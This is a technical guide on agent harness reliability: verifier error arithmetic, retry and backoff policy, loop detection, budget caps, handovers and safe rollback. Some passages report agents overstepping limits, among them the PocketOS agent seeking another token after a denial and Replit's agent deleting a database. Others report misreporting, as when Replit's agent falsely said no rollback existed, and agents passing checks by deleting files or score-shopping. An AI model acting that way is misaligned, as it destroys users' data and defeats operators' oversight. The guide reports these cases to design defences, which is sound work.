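A judge's warnings help only if something acts on them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent whose automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although people found 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about possible bugs in 125. Its scoring form had no category for errors in the cart or the order confirmation, so nearly all of those notes went under "brand voice". The gate did not use the judge's scores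 and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can change with the runs it reads, so a published accuracy figure doesn't generally carry over from one agent to another. It recommends that people audit a random sample of the operator's own runs.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

Suppose the agent gets a step right 80% of the time, and a check catches 90% of wrong attempts but also rejects 5% of right ones. The harness discards each rejected attempt and retries from the same state.

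Of all attempts, 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% are right and accepted, and 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% are wrong and accepted. The check therefore accepts 78% of attempts, and 2/78 = 2.6% of accepted steps are wrong. Over 40 steps, the chance that every accepted step is right is (76/78)⁴⁰, or about 35%. Without the check, it would be 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. With the check, the 40 steps take about 51 attempts instead of 40, plus the checks.

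| Change | Attempts accepted | Accepted steps that are wrong | 40-step runs free of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 78% | 2.6% | 35% |
| Halve false rejections, from 5% to 2.5% | 80% | 2.5% | 36% |
| Halve missed errors, from 10% to 5% | 77% | 1.3% | 59% |
| Halve the agent's errors, from 20% to 10% | 86.5% | 1.2% | 63% |
| Cut missed errors to 1% | 76% | 0.3% | 90% |

The share of errors that the check catches is the figure most worth improving, because adding a postcondition or a test is ordinary programming. Halving the agent's errors would help slightly more than halving the errors the check misses, but the operator usually can't make the model twice as accurate. Reducing false rejections mainly saves time.

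Two checks that each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%, but only if their misses are independent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) warns that this is unlikely when checks share inputs or authors. Two sets of tests written by the same agent would both accept the misread column. Repeated attempts also give a flawed check more chances to accept bad work.

A final check still helps after all the step checks. If it has the same error rates as the step checks, 40% of runs pass it, and 16% of those contain an error, compared with 65% of all runs before the check.

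False rejections do more harm if the agent tries to repair its work in place. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the condition under which checking helps:

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *r* > *p* × *f* × *b*

Suppose a check catches 90% of errors (*c*) and raises false alarms on 5% of correct steps (*f*). The agent repairs 50% of the errors caught (*r*), and it breaks good work in 10% of false alarms (*b*) by trying to fix a step that was already right. If the agent gets 80% of steps right (*p*), checking repairs 9% of all steps and breaks 0.4%. If the agent gets 99% right, checking repairs 0.45% and breaks 0.5%, so it does slightly more harm than good. Restoring the checkpoint before the agent tries again avoids that damage.

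### When a check blocks harm but the task still fails

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what happens after a check stops an agent. They used 165 simulated airline and retail tasks, each with rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted every task three times under each of three designs, for 2,970 runs in total:

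- The agent acted directly.
- The model planned each action, proposed it and then checked it for general mistakes.
- The model did the same, but the checking stage also had the company's rules.

A rejected action went back to the agent with the reason. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through. This happened in only 28 runs.

In GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, the checks intercepted 94% of the proposals that broke a rule. Overall success hardly changed, from 21.2% when the agent acted directly to 21.5% with the rule-based check. Only 0.6% of the runs with that check succeeded without breaking a rule, and this figure was below 5% in almost all settings. Many violations involved made-up customer or order numbers, which a model reading text can't easily recognise as false. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that didn't appear in an earlier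 tool result.

Some agents recovered after a check blocked an unsafe action. One tried to change a flight without identifying the customer, received the rejection, asked for a passport number and finished the task safely. But in nearly 85% of interventions, the check prevented the harm and the agent then found no safe alternative, so it repeated itself or stalled. GPT-OSS-20B recovered from 8 of 25 safety rejections in the airline tasks and from none of three in the retail tasks.

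The two designs with checks used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent acting directly. Some of those tokens went to planning, so the figures overstate how many tokens checking alone uses. Larger models may also recover better. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on controlling agents, notes that nobody has independently replicated the result and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

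Other evidence supports this, though. Im found that checks before each change didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes, and that some blocked valid work. In one run, the checking model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The harness had cut each message to 800 characters, and the order's status came at character 950. In *AgentRewind*, a safety model reviewed every action on long engineering tasks. With this review, GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer tasks than when it carried on after each failure, while a smaller model did about as well either way.

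A blocking check should read the facts it needs directly from the source. When it rejects a step, the error message should include the missing fact and an allowed next step. If the agent still can't proceed, the harness should restore the last good state and ask a person for help.

### Where to check and how often

How often to check depends mostly on what a check costs. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses an agent that checks every *k* steps and rolls back the whole group if the check fails. Suppose the check is perfect, a step costs 1, a check costs *c* and each step is wrong with probability *ε*. A group succeeds with probability (1 − *ε*)ᵏ, so the average cost per finished step is

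(*k* + *c*) / (*k* × (1 − *ε*)ᵏ).

With an error in 1% of steps, a 40-step job gives these costs per finished step:

| Cost of one check | Check every step | Check every 10 steps | Check once, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a step, such as a database query | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| As much as a step, such as a model's review | 2.02 | 1.22 | 1.53 |

Cheap program checks should follow every step that changes something, while model reviews should be about ten steps apart or placed where they matter most. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a model compared alternative actions at selected points in a coding task. When it did this only as the agent was finishing, which covered 4% of steps, the agent solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the cost of running without checks. When it did this every five steps, which covered 21% of steps, the agent solved 75.0%. The difference is small, but the extra checks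 did not improve the success rate.

The formula doesn't cover payments and emails, which a rollback can't undo. Those need a check beforehand, whatever the interval.

| Point in the billing job | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| After each edit or command, steps 11 to 24 | Exit code, list of changed files, quick tests that include five renewal dates taken from contracts | Return the error to the agent; restore the previous checkpoint if the repair fails |
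| Before marking the step 24 checkpoint as good | Full tests, run from the control zone; one model review of the code changes | Leave the checkpoint unmarked and look for the step that caused the fault |
| After each migration command, steps 25 to 28 | Table layout, number of customers, dates compared with the snapshot | Restore the snapshot and the matching workspace checkpoint |
| Before reserving the $1,200 at step 30 | A program compares the customer, amount and due date with the contract | Don't send the request |
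| After step 30 | The payment service lists exactly one reservation with the logged key | If the answer is unclear, wait and ask again |
| Before collecting the money or sending the emails | Rebuild the code in a clean environment, migrate a fresh copy of the data and run all tests; one model review of the whole job; a person reads the email and the recipients | Release the reservation and send nothing |
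| After collecting the money and sending the emails | One charge and one email per customer, read from the services | Stop and hand the case to a person |

The two model reviews, at 30,000 tokens each, would add 5% to the job's 1.2 million tokens, and the other automatic checks don't use a model. Most of the extra work would fall to the operator, who has to look up the five contracts and write the comparisons before the run starts. The misread column would then fail a test the first time the new code ran. The agent would have to redo a few edits, and the customer whose renewal was months away would not be charged.

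## Limiting retries: when to try again, wait or stop

Retrying a failed call or a rejected step is often right, but what has to change first depends on the failure. If the payment service is briefly overloaded, the harness only has to wait, but waiting won't fix a request that contains a customer number that doesn't exist. Every attempt also uses tokens and time, adds load to a service that may already be overloaded, and creates another chance that a wrong result passes the checks.

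### Matching the response to the failure

The harness should sort each failure into one of five types before it sends anything again.

| Type | Typical sign | Response | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | Rate limit, "service unavailable", refused connection | Wait, then send the same request | After four attempts |
| Permanent error | Malformed request, unknown customer | Pass the error to the agent, which changes the request | After three different corrections |
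| Unknown outcome | Request sent, no reply | Find out whether it took effect, or resend it with its logged idempotency key | When the service can't give an answer |
| Wrong plan | Calls succeed but the same check keeps failing | Return to a checkpoint from before the mistake | After three returns in the whole job |
| Missing permission | Access denied | Ask a person, and don't try another route | At once |

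Before retrying a failed request, the harness should check whether the request could have changed anything, because error codes alone don't show that. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the software libraries that Amazon's cloud business gives its customers treat a dropped connection as temporary and retry the request automatically. That suits a request to list files, but if the connection drops after a request to charge $1,200, the charge may or may not have gone through.

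Some errors that look permanent are temporary. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* notes that a change can take time to spread through a large system, so a request that returns "not found" just after the agent created a record may succeed later. One delayed retry is reasonable in that case.

AWS's libraries never retry a denied request, but an agent may look for a way around the denial. The PocketOS agent, for example, searched for another token after a credential mismatch. After a refusal, the broker should block every other route to the same resource until a person replies. The error message should include instructions for asking and list the work the agent can continue while it waits.

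### Waiting between attempts

With exponential backoff, the longest possible wait doubles after each failure until it reaches a cap. Jitter makes the actual wait random. AWS uses this formula, where *r* is 0 for the first retry:

delay = random(0, 1) × min(cap, base × 2ʳ)

A base of 1 second and a cap of 30 seconds give this schedule:

| Attempt | Longest wait before it | Average wait | Average total wait so far |
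|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 2 | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 3 | 2 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
| 4 | 4 s | 2 s | 3.5 s |
| 5 | 8 s | 4 s | 7.5 s |
| 6 | 16 s | 8 s | 15.5 s |
| 7 | 30 s (32 before the cap) | 15 s | 30.5 s |
| 8 | 30 s | 15 s | 45.5 s |

Without the random factor, a thousand agents that hit an error at the same time would all retry at the same time and could overload the service again. AWS's defaults are a base delay of 50 milliseconds for temporary faults and 1 second for rate limits, a cap of 20 seconds, and three attempts in total. If the service's reply includes a waiting time, the harness should follow it.

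Backoff only postpones requests. This helps with a short burst of traffic but does not fix a lasting overload, as AWS engineer Brooker explains in *What is Backoff For?* (2022).

The harness should wait and retry without involving the model. If it passes every temporary error to the model, each retry needs another model call. At 30,000 tokens a step, seven retries would use 210,000 tokens, more than a sixth of the normal total for the whole billing job.

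If the time limit on calls is too short, the caller gives up on slow calls that succeed, without knowing whether they worked. Amazon chooses an acceptable rate of false timeouts and sets the limit to match. For a rate of 0.1%, the limit is the response time that 99.9% of calls stay under.

### Retries at several layers

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes an example with an overloaded database below three layers of software. If each layer makes four attempts, one user click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. Amazon's example has five layers with three tries each, for 243 requests.

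An agent can easily have three such layers. The payment service's client library retries, the harness retries the failed tool call, and the model reads the error and makes the call again. With four attempts at each layer, the renewal at step 30 could go out up to 64 times, and a service that doesn't recognise duplicates might charge the customer for several of them. A supervisor that runs the failing job up to four times in total would raise the maximum to 256.

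Google's *Handling Overload* recommends retrying only in the layer directly above the one that rejected the request. That layer then returns an "overloaded; don't retry" error to the layers above it. For an agent, the simplest arrangement is to turn off retries in the client library and let the harness make all the attempts. If they all fail, the harness gives the model a final error that lists them.

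### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

A retry limit on each request doesn't protect a service when thousands of requests fail at once. Google therefore combines a limit of three attempts per request with a budget for each client, which may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. In Google's worst case, traffic almost triples with the per-request limit alone, but adding the budget holds it to about 1.1 times its original level.

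AWS limits retries with a token bucket, whose tokens are permits to retry, unrelated to a model's tokens. The bucket starts with 500. A retry after a temporary fault removes 14, a successful retry puts back the tokens it removed, and a request that succeeds the first time adds 1. An empty bucket blocks retries but not first attempts. About 35 unsuccessful retries in a row would empty it.

A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service once the share of errors passes a threshold, and later lets some through to see whether the service has recovered. Amazon is wary of breakers because they make a system switch between two modes, which is hard to test and can delay recovery. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated a milder version that blocks only retries. Both this breaker and the token bucket avoided most of the extra load that three fixed retries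 caused at high failure rates. Both worked less well when the same traffic came from 1,000 small clients instead of 10 large ones, because each client saw too few calls to judge the failure rate. The breakers tripped too early and the token buckets emptied too slowly.

A single agent run makes only a few calls to an outside service, as the billing job does with the payment service. A company that runs many agents should therefore keep one retry budget per service in the broker, shared by all runs. Brooker points out that shared state makes a system more complex, but a broker that handles every request already has the information needed to track the budget.

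Many programs lack such protection. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) examined 200 popular Python projects and found explicit retry code in 23. Of those, 61% had at least one configuration without backoff, and 96% never randomised the wait. In its simulation of a failure that hit many requests together, ordinary retries lowered the success rate from 55.4% without retries to 41.5%.

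### Why extra attempts help less than expected

Retrying can work once an overloaded service recovers, but a model that misunderstands a task often misunderstands it again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 50% per attempt, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had each of ten coding agents try every one of 280 chains of 20 requests eight times. Each request in a chain built on the previous one. The last column below gives the number of independent attempts that would have produced the measured result.

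| Model | One attempt | Eight attempts, if independent | Eight attempts, measured | Worth in independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | Over 99.9% | 83.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 99.8% | 63.9% | 1.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 99.7% | 77.5% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 98.1% | 60.0% | 1.8 |

The agents tended to fail the same chains. On their first attempts, all ten agents failed 16% of the chains and all ten completed another 16%. If the failures had been unrelated, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. Switching to a different model after a failure therefore doesn't guarantee an independent chance of success.

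*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple mixture. The model can never solve some share *F* of cases, and it fails each attempt at the rest with probability *e*. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then

*F* + (1 − *F*) × *e*ⁿ.

If Opus 5.5 could never complete 16% of the chains and had the same chance of completing each of the others, that chance would be about 79% per attempt. A second attempt would add 14 percentage points to the completion rate, a third would add 3, and the next five would add less than 1 in total. The chains actually vary in difficulty, so the gains would shrink more gradually, but the first two or three attempts would still bring most of the benefit.

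Banking tasks show the same split. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), four models each tried 25 tasks eight times, and each had between 5 and 8 tasks that it never fully passed. Retrying is still worthwhile on tasks where results vary. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one agent had mixed results on 49% of 79 tasks and another on 57%.

*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that *k* correlated attempts count as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their results. At a correlation of 0.5, eight attempts count as about 1.8, and no number of attempts counts as more than 2.

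An attempt can even make the next one worse if the failed work stays in the context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives the first attempt a success probability *p*₀ and each later one a probability *p*₁. The chance of success within *K* attempts is

*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) × [1 − (1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹].

If the first attempt has a 50% chance of success (*p*₀), and the state it leaves behind when it fails reduces each retry's chance (*p*₁) to 20%, at least one of four attempts succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 94% for four independent attempts at 50% each.

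#### What to change before trying again

Telling an agent more about what failed helps more than giving it another attempt. When Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that verification had failed, the agents repaired about 30% of their mistakes in the first round. Repeating the same message raised that to between 54% and 59% after eight rounds, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 points. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of the original message. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an exploratory study, the share of bugs repaired was an estimated 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points higher when retries included a record of the failure than with plain retries.

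A retry can also replace good work with bad. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) used a detector to flag 540 answers that a model had probably got wrong, and replaced each one with a second try. The second try corrected 58 of the 473 answers that were wrong and spoiled 50 of the 67 that were right, for a net gain of 8. At those rates, about 86% of the flagged answers must be wrong for retrying to break even. The harness should keep the earlier result unless the new one does better on an independent check.

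Coding agents seem to handle false alarms better. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, the work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs.

### How repeated submissions defeat a check

Suppose an agent can't do a task at all, and a check misses 10% of wrong results. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one wrong result passes within *m* submissions is 1 − 0.9ᵐ. That is 10% for one submission, 27% for three and 65% for ten.

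A pass after several rejections is also weaker evidence that the result is right than a pass on the first try, because the rejections suggest that the agent can't do the task. The table assumes that the agent can't do 10% of steps and gets the others right 80% of the time. It also assumes that the check misses 10% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones.

| First pass on submission | Chance that the accepted result is wrong |
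|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 5 | 80% |

Under these assumptions, a limit of three submissions is sensible, and a pass on the third deserves a person's attention.

The 10% may be optimistic. *Bounded Loops* tested the checks in a catalogue of automated agent tasks and found 47 in released code that were open to "vacuity", meaning that they pass when the thing they should examine is missing. An agent could pass such a check by deleting the file. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 deliberately broken results, but they passed 23.3% of results broken in a new way. At that rate, an agent that submitted wrong work three times would get at least one submission through 55% of the time.

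Misses are rarely independent, either. A fixed test gives the same result on the same files every time, so resubmitting them gains nothing. But an agent that keeps revising its work after rejections may find the gap in the test sooner than it would by chance.

To limit this, the harness can compare a hash of the submitted files with the versions recorded in earlier verdicts:

- If the agent submits files that already have a verdict, the harness returns the stored verdict without running the check again.
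- If the check itself crashed, the rerun counts as a new verification attempt, not a new submission. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls it "score-shopping" to rerun a check that always gives the same verdict until it passes.
- If the files have changed, the harness counts a new submission against the limit.

Detailed feedback helps an agent repair its work, but also helps it fit that work to the test. The final check should include cases the agent has never seen, and a person should handle any failures on those cases.

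### Detecting loops and lack of progress

A loop is easiest to detect when the agent repeats a call exactly. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models, 31% of failed actions were byte-for-byte copies of one that had already failed in the same run. Telling the model not to repeat itself did not fix this, so the harness has to refuse the repeated call or end the attempt.

The alarm for three identical calls with the same result should also catch calls that differ only trivially, so the harness should standardize the order and spacing of arguments before it compares calls.

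An agent can also alternate between two edits that undo each other. The harness can detect this by hashing the workspace after every step and checking for repeated hashes. If an agent fails to make progress without repeating itself exactly, the harness needs a measure of progress that the agent doesn't control, such as the number of passing tests.

*AgentRewind* ended a test run when an agent's submissions had failed on the same requirement five times in a row. Agents that continued from their current state stopped improving earlier than those that restarted or rewound. After two or three consecutive failures on the same requirement, returning to an earlier checkpoint is probably a better use of the budget than attempting another repair.

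### Caps, and why the counters must survive a rollback

Some unproductive runs trigger no alarm, so every job also needs caps on steps, tokens, money and time. Each cap catches different problems. A single command that hangs uses up time but no steps, while an agent with a very large context can spend a lot of money in a few steps. The 63-hour loop that MongoDB described second-hand cost only about $67 an hour, which might not have looked alarming at any given moment.

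Caps should be based on earlier successful runs of similar jobs with the same model. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash typically made 739 model calls per chain and GPT-6 Astra made 182, although they completed about the same share. A cap based on GPT-6 Astra's runs would have ended most of GLM-5.3-Flash's. Raising a cap doesn't always help a failing agent. One agent in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* often reached its token limit, but a higher limit didn't raise its success rate.

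The harness should check the caps before each model call, counting the call's largest possible cost as already spent. It should also reserve part of the budget, as *Bounded Loops* does, so that a run that hits its cap can still write a handover. Helper agents should draw on the same budget as the agent that started them. Google's engineers handle time in a similar way, passing each request's remaining time down to every service that works on it.

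A rollback returns the files to an earlier state, but it doesn't recover the money already spent. The counters are in the control zone so that a rollback can't reset them. Otherwise, a job that always failed at step 30 could repeat indefinitely. The counters should also be attached to the job, not to a process or a run, so that restarting the job doesn't reset them.

*Bounded Loops* shows that a job can run forever even when each step has its own limit on attempts, if a later step can send work back to an earlier one and reset its attempt count. A single limit *R* on these returns across the whole job prevents this. The maximum number of attempts is then (*R* + 1) times the sum of the limits for the individual steps.

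With 40 steps, three attempts per step and three returns, the billing job could make up to 480 attempts and use 14.4 million tokens, 12 times the normal amount. That is far too high, so the job also needs a lower overall cap.

### Stopping safely and handing over

When a limit ends the run, the harness should do the following in order:

1. Refuse new tool calls, end the agent's processes and close its database sessions.
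2. List every call that has no recorded result, and query the outside services about each one.
3. Save the workspace as it is, so that someone can study the failure.
4. Restore anything half-finished, such as a partly migrated database, and release any payment reservation that the job no longer needs.
5. Withdraw the job's credentials and record the reason for stopping.
6. Send the handover to a named person, and don't restart the job until that person replies.

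If the outcome of a payment is still unknown, the harness should leave that payment alone in step 4. The recorded reason should come from a short fixed list, such as "budget reached", "same check failed three times" or "permission needed", so the operator can count how often each occurs. The harness should write the handover from its own records, because the model may be unavailable or may have caused the problem.

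If the billing job stopped at step 30, a handover like this would let a person act without reading the trace: "The request to reserve $1,200 for customer 4417 went out at 14:02:11 and got no reply. The payment service shows no reservation so far, but the request may still be in a queue. The renewal is due on 9 March. No emails have gone out. Please check the payment dashboard, then choose whether to resend the request with its original key or cancel it."

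### Limits for the billing job

These limits assume that the job normally takes 40 steps, 1.2 million tokens and two hours.

| Situation | Limit | When the job reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault in a service or the model provider | Four attempts by the harness, with the 1-second and 30-second schedule; no retries in the client library | Pause the steps that depend on the service; stop if it is still down after 30 minutes |
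| Request that the service rejects as invalid | Three different corrections | Stop and report the rejected requests |
| No reply to the reservation at step 30 | No resending without the logged key; status queries for up to 30 minutes | Ask a person, well before the renewal is due |
| Migration command fails at steps 25 to 28 | Restore the snapshot and matching workspace once, then repeat | Restore again and ask a person |
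| Code fails the tests at step 24 | Three different versions; a person reviews a pass on the third | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Returns to an earlier checkpoint | Three in the whole job | Stop |
| Same call and same result | Three times | Refuse the call and pause the agent |
| Missing permission | No attempts by another route | Ask a person at once |
| Whole job | 80 steps, 2.4 million tokens (240,000 of them held back for the handover) and four hours | Stop and hand over |

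The operator should review these numbers after the first 20 or so runs. If healthy runs often reach a cap, that cap is too low. If failed runs usually use up the whole budget before anything stops them, the loop and progress rules are too loose.

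## Restoring a run and resuming it safely

The limits above let the billing job return to an earlier checkpoint three times. Restoring the old files takes milliseconds, but the payment service, the staging database and the approvals people gave all stay as they are now. Most of the work of restoring a run is handling the mismatch between the old files and the current state of everything else.

Suppose the agent misreads the column at step 12, migrates the staging database at steps 25 to 28 and reserves $1,200 on a customer's card at step 30. At step 33, a comparison with the signed contracts shows that this customer's renewal is months away. The emails are still in the outbox. The harness or the operator then works through nine stages.

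| | Stage | In the billing job | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop the agent and every program it started | End the agent's process, the test server and the database session | A live program could write to files while the harness replaces them |
| 2 | Preserve the evidence | Copy the workspace and the staging database as they are | The restore will overwrite them |
| 3 | List the run's external effects and settle each one | Release the reservation, confirm with the payment service that it is gone, and delete the emails from the outbox | The restored conversation won't mention them |
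| 4 | Choose a checkpoint from before the cause | The one after step 11 | Every later checkpoint contains the mistake |
| 5 | Restore the environment and the context together | Files and conversation from step 11, database snapshot from before step 25 | Parts from different moments contradict each other |
| 6 | Add a note on what failed | Name the misread column | Without it, the agent may make the same choice again |
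| 7 | Renew approvals, credentials and facts that depend on time | Get new tokens from the broker and read the customer's record again | They may have expired, or the first attempt may have used them up |
| 8 | Repeat the checks | Compare files, database and payment service with what the checkpoint should contain | The restore itself can go wrong |
| 9 | Resume or hand over | Continue from step 12 under a new run identifier | Some problems need a person |

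The copies of the failed state take up little space on copy-on-write storage, and they let the operator return to that state if the restore makes things worse.

Zhang explains why Agent libOS handles outside effects early when it restarts. It settles pending calls to outside services before it releases the permissions reserved for them, and it resumes tasks last. If it released the permissions first, it couldn't give one back after learning that a call had never started.

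### Finding out what can be restored

Choosing a checkpoint or backup requires knowing which ones exist, and the agent is a poor source for that. After Replit's agent deleted a database in July 2025, it told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then wrote, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes, files and the conversation.

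Fortune (2025) wrote that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis credited the company's checkpoints. Both accounts can be true if Lemkin started the rollback by hand.

Purvis said the agent had hallucinated its answer, and that Replit had since made it search the documentation before replying. That should improve its answers, but documentation describes what ought to be possible and can't confirm that a particular backup exists or is complete. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which does more to prevent the deletion.

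The reliable way to check for backups is to list the snapshots through the platform's own dashboard or command. The operator should then restore one into a separate, empty database and compare the number of records and the date of the newest one with what the company expects. Only if these match should the restored copy replace the live database. Meanwhile, nobody should delete the damaged volume to start over, since on some platforms that has deleted the backups too.

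### A checkpoint from before the cause

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates restoring a state from deciding whether it is fit to use, because a consistent snapshot may still contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Returning to the latest checkpoint is therefore a policy choice, and often a poor one, as the billing job's step 24 checkpoint shows.

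The exact cause is often uncertain, since a model's first guess at the faulty step in a long run is usually wrong. Going back too far uses fewer tokens than not going back far enough. If the operator restores the checkpoint after step 8, the agent repeats three good steps, which takes about 90,000 tokens. If the operator restores the one after step 14, the restored state still contains the mistake, and the agent may spend 570,000 tokens repeating steps 15 to 33 before the same symptom appears.

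The argument for restoring from an earlier point is weaker when that means going back past another external effect, because each one adds something to settle. This run has no external effects between steps 8 and 25.

### Continuing, restarting or rewinding

*AgentRewind*, published in August 2026, tests whether going back to an earlier point works better than carrying on. Its system, also called AgentRewind, runs between the agent and its tools. It saves the files and conversation together each time the model makes a decision, and gives the agent two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier points, with a summary of what the agent did and changed after each. To go back, the agent gives the other tool its chosen point and a note on what it tried and learned.

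The system then ends the current process and starts a new one with nothing in memory. The new process restores the files and rebuilds the conversation from the log, without calling the model or rerunning any commands. It adds a single message containing the notes from every rewind so far, and the model then chooses its next action.

The system restores only the workspace. If the workspace is a Git repository, a rewind restores the files but not the commit history, so commits from the abandoned attempt remain. In the billing job, a later push could publish the wrong date code unless the harness also moves the branch back to where it was at the checkpoint.

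#### The MettleBench tests

The main test used MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each assignment has 5 to 12 requirements that depend on one another, and a program checks them in a fixed order. The agent never sees the list of requirements. After each submission it learns only the first one it has failed, and can then keep working. In one assignment, it has to remove leaked passwords from a Git repository's history and recover colleagues' lost commits, but removing the passwords first permanently destroys those commits.

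A language model wrote the assignments, and only those that passed three automatic tests were kept. A reference solution that never rewinds had to meet every requirement, a run that did the work in the wrong order had to fail, and the untouched workspace had to fail. Every assignment can therefore be solved without rewinding, but each has a wrong order that leads to failure, which makes rewinding more valuable than it would be in everyday work.

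The team set no limit on steps, time or tokens, but it stopped a run after five failures in a row on the same requirement.

| After a rejected submission | Files | Conversation | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Kept | Kept | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart | Reset to the start | Cleared, except for a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
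| Rewind | Returned to the chosen point | Returned to the same point, with the notes added | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Rewinding helped modestly on tasks that took short runs and much more on longer ones. It also raised success by 16 and 23 percentage points with two other harnesses. Restarting did better than continuing on MettleBench but worse on Terminal-Bench 2.0, perhaps because Terminal-Bench tasks involve less lasting damage and a restart throws away good work. Rewinding solved four more of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks than continuing did, which is probably a better guide to ordinary work than the 26-point gain on MettleBench.

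In another test, the team took 50 runs that had already failed the same requirement five times and made two copies of each. Both copies received the same account of the failure and a request to try something different, but only one could rewind. Rewinding rescued 30% of the runs, against 8% for continuing. Even with rewinding, 35 of the 50 stayed stuck, so an agent still needs someone to hand over to.

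#### What a partial rewind does

The team also removed one part of the rewind at a time, using GPT-5.4.

| What the rewind did | Success on MettleBench |
|---|---|
| Restored files and conversation, added the note | 87.8% |
| Restored files, added the note, left the conversation as it was | 65.9% |
| Restored files and conversation, no note | 51.2% |
| Restored the conversation, added the note, left the files as they were | 43.9% |
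| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than never rewinding. When the conversation is rewound but the files are not, the agent works in a directory that doesn't match what it remembers. The temperature setting probably explains the result without a note. The team ran the model at temperature 0, which makes it pick its most probable output, so an agent that returns to the same point with the same context will tend to make the same choice.

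#### The Astropy case

One assignment shows how the three strategies differ. The agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and then build a catalogue of image files. Six of those files were deliberately broken test cases that had to stay unchanged.

The agent that continued the run repaired the library correctly, but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It later made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements.

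The restarting agent got the original files back on every attempt and lost its repairs each time. After 26 restarts, it had met 8.

The rewinding agent made the same mistake with the setting. It went back to just before it ran the catalogue program. This kept the repairs and restored the six files, and the agent's note described what the wrong setting had destroyed. It ran the program again with the right setting and met all 10 requirements.

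In such tests, the agent can reasonably choose when and how far to rewind, because everything at stake is in the workspace. In the billing job, the harness should block any rewind past an external effect until that effect is settled.

### When a faithful restore is still unsafe

A rollback can work as documented and still leave the run in a dangerous state. *Safe to Resume?*, also from August 2026, describes five ways this happens, all of which could affect the billing job.

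| Failure | In the billing job | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits state that the run needs | The files go back to step 11, but the test server still runs the later code | Restart every program from the restored files |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The conversation contains test results for code that is no longer there | Restore all parts by one checkpoint identifier |
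| The outside world has changed | The conversation lists a customer as active who has since cancelled | Read outside facts again before acting on them |
| The agent chooses differently the second time | The operator approved one migration plan, and the agent now writes another | Tie each approval and test result to the exact version it covered |
| An outside effect remains but the record of it is gone | The agent reserves the $1,200 again | Keep the list of effects in the control zone |

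To measure how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks on each of five frameworks, for 1,735 runs. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run with the framework's own mechanism and repeated the later steps where necessary. A program built on language models flagged failures, and manual inspection found that 98.7% of them were real.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All 1,735 runs |
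|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 67.2% |
| Parts from different moments | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 11.4% |
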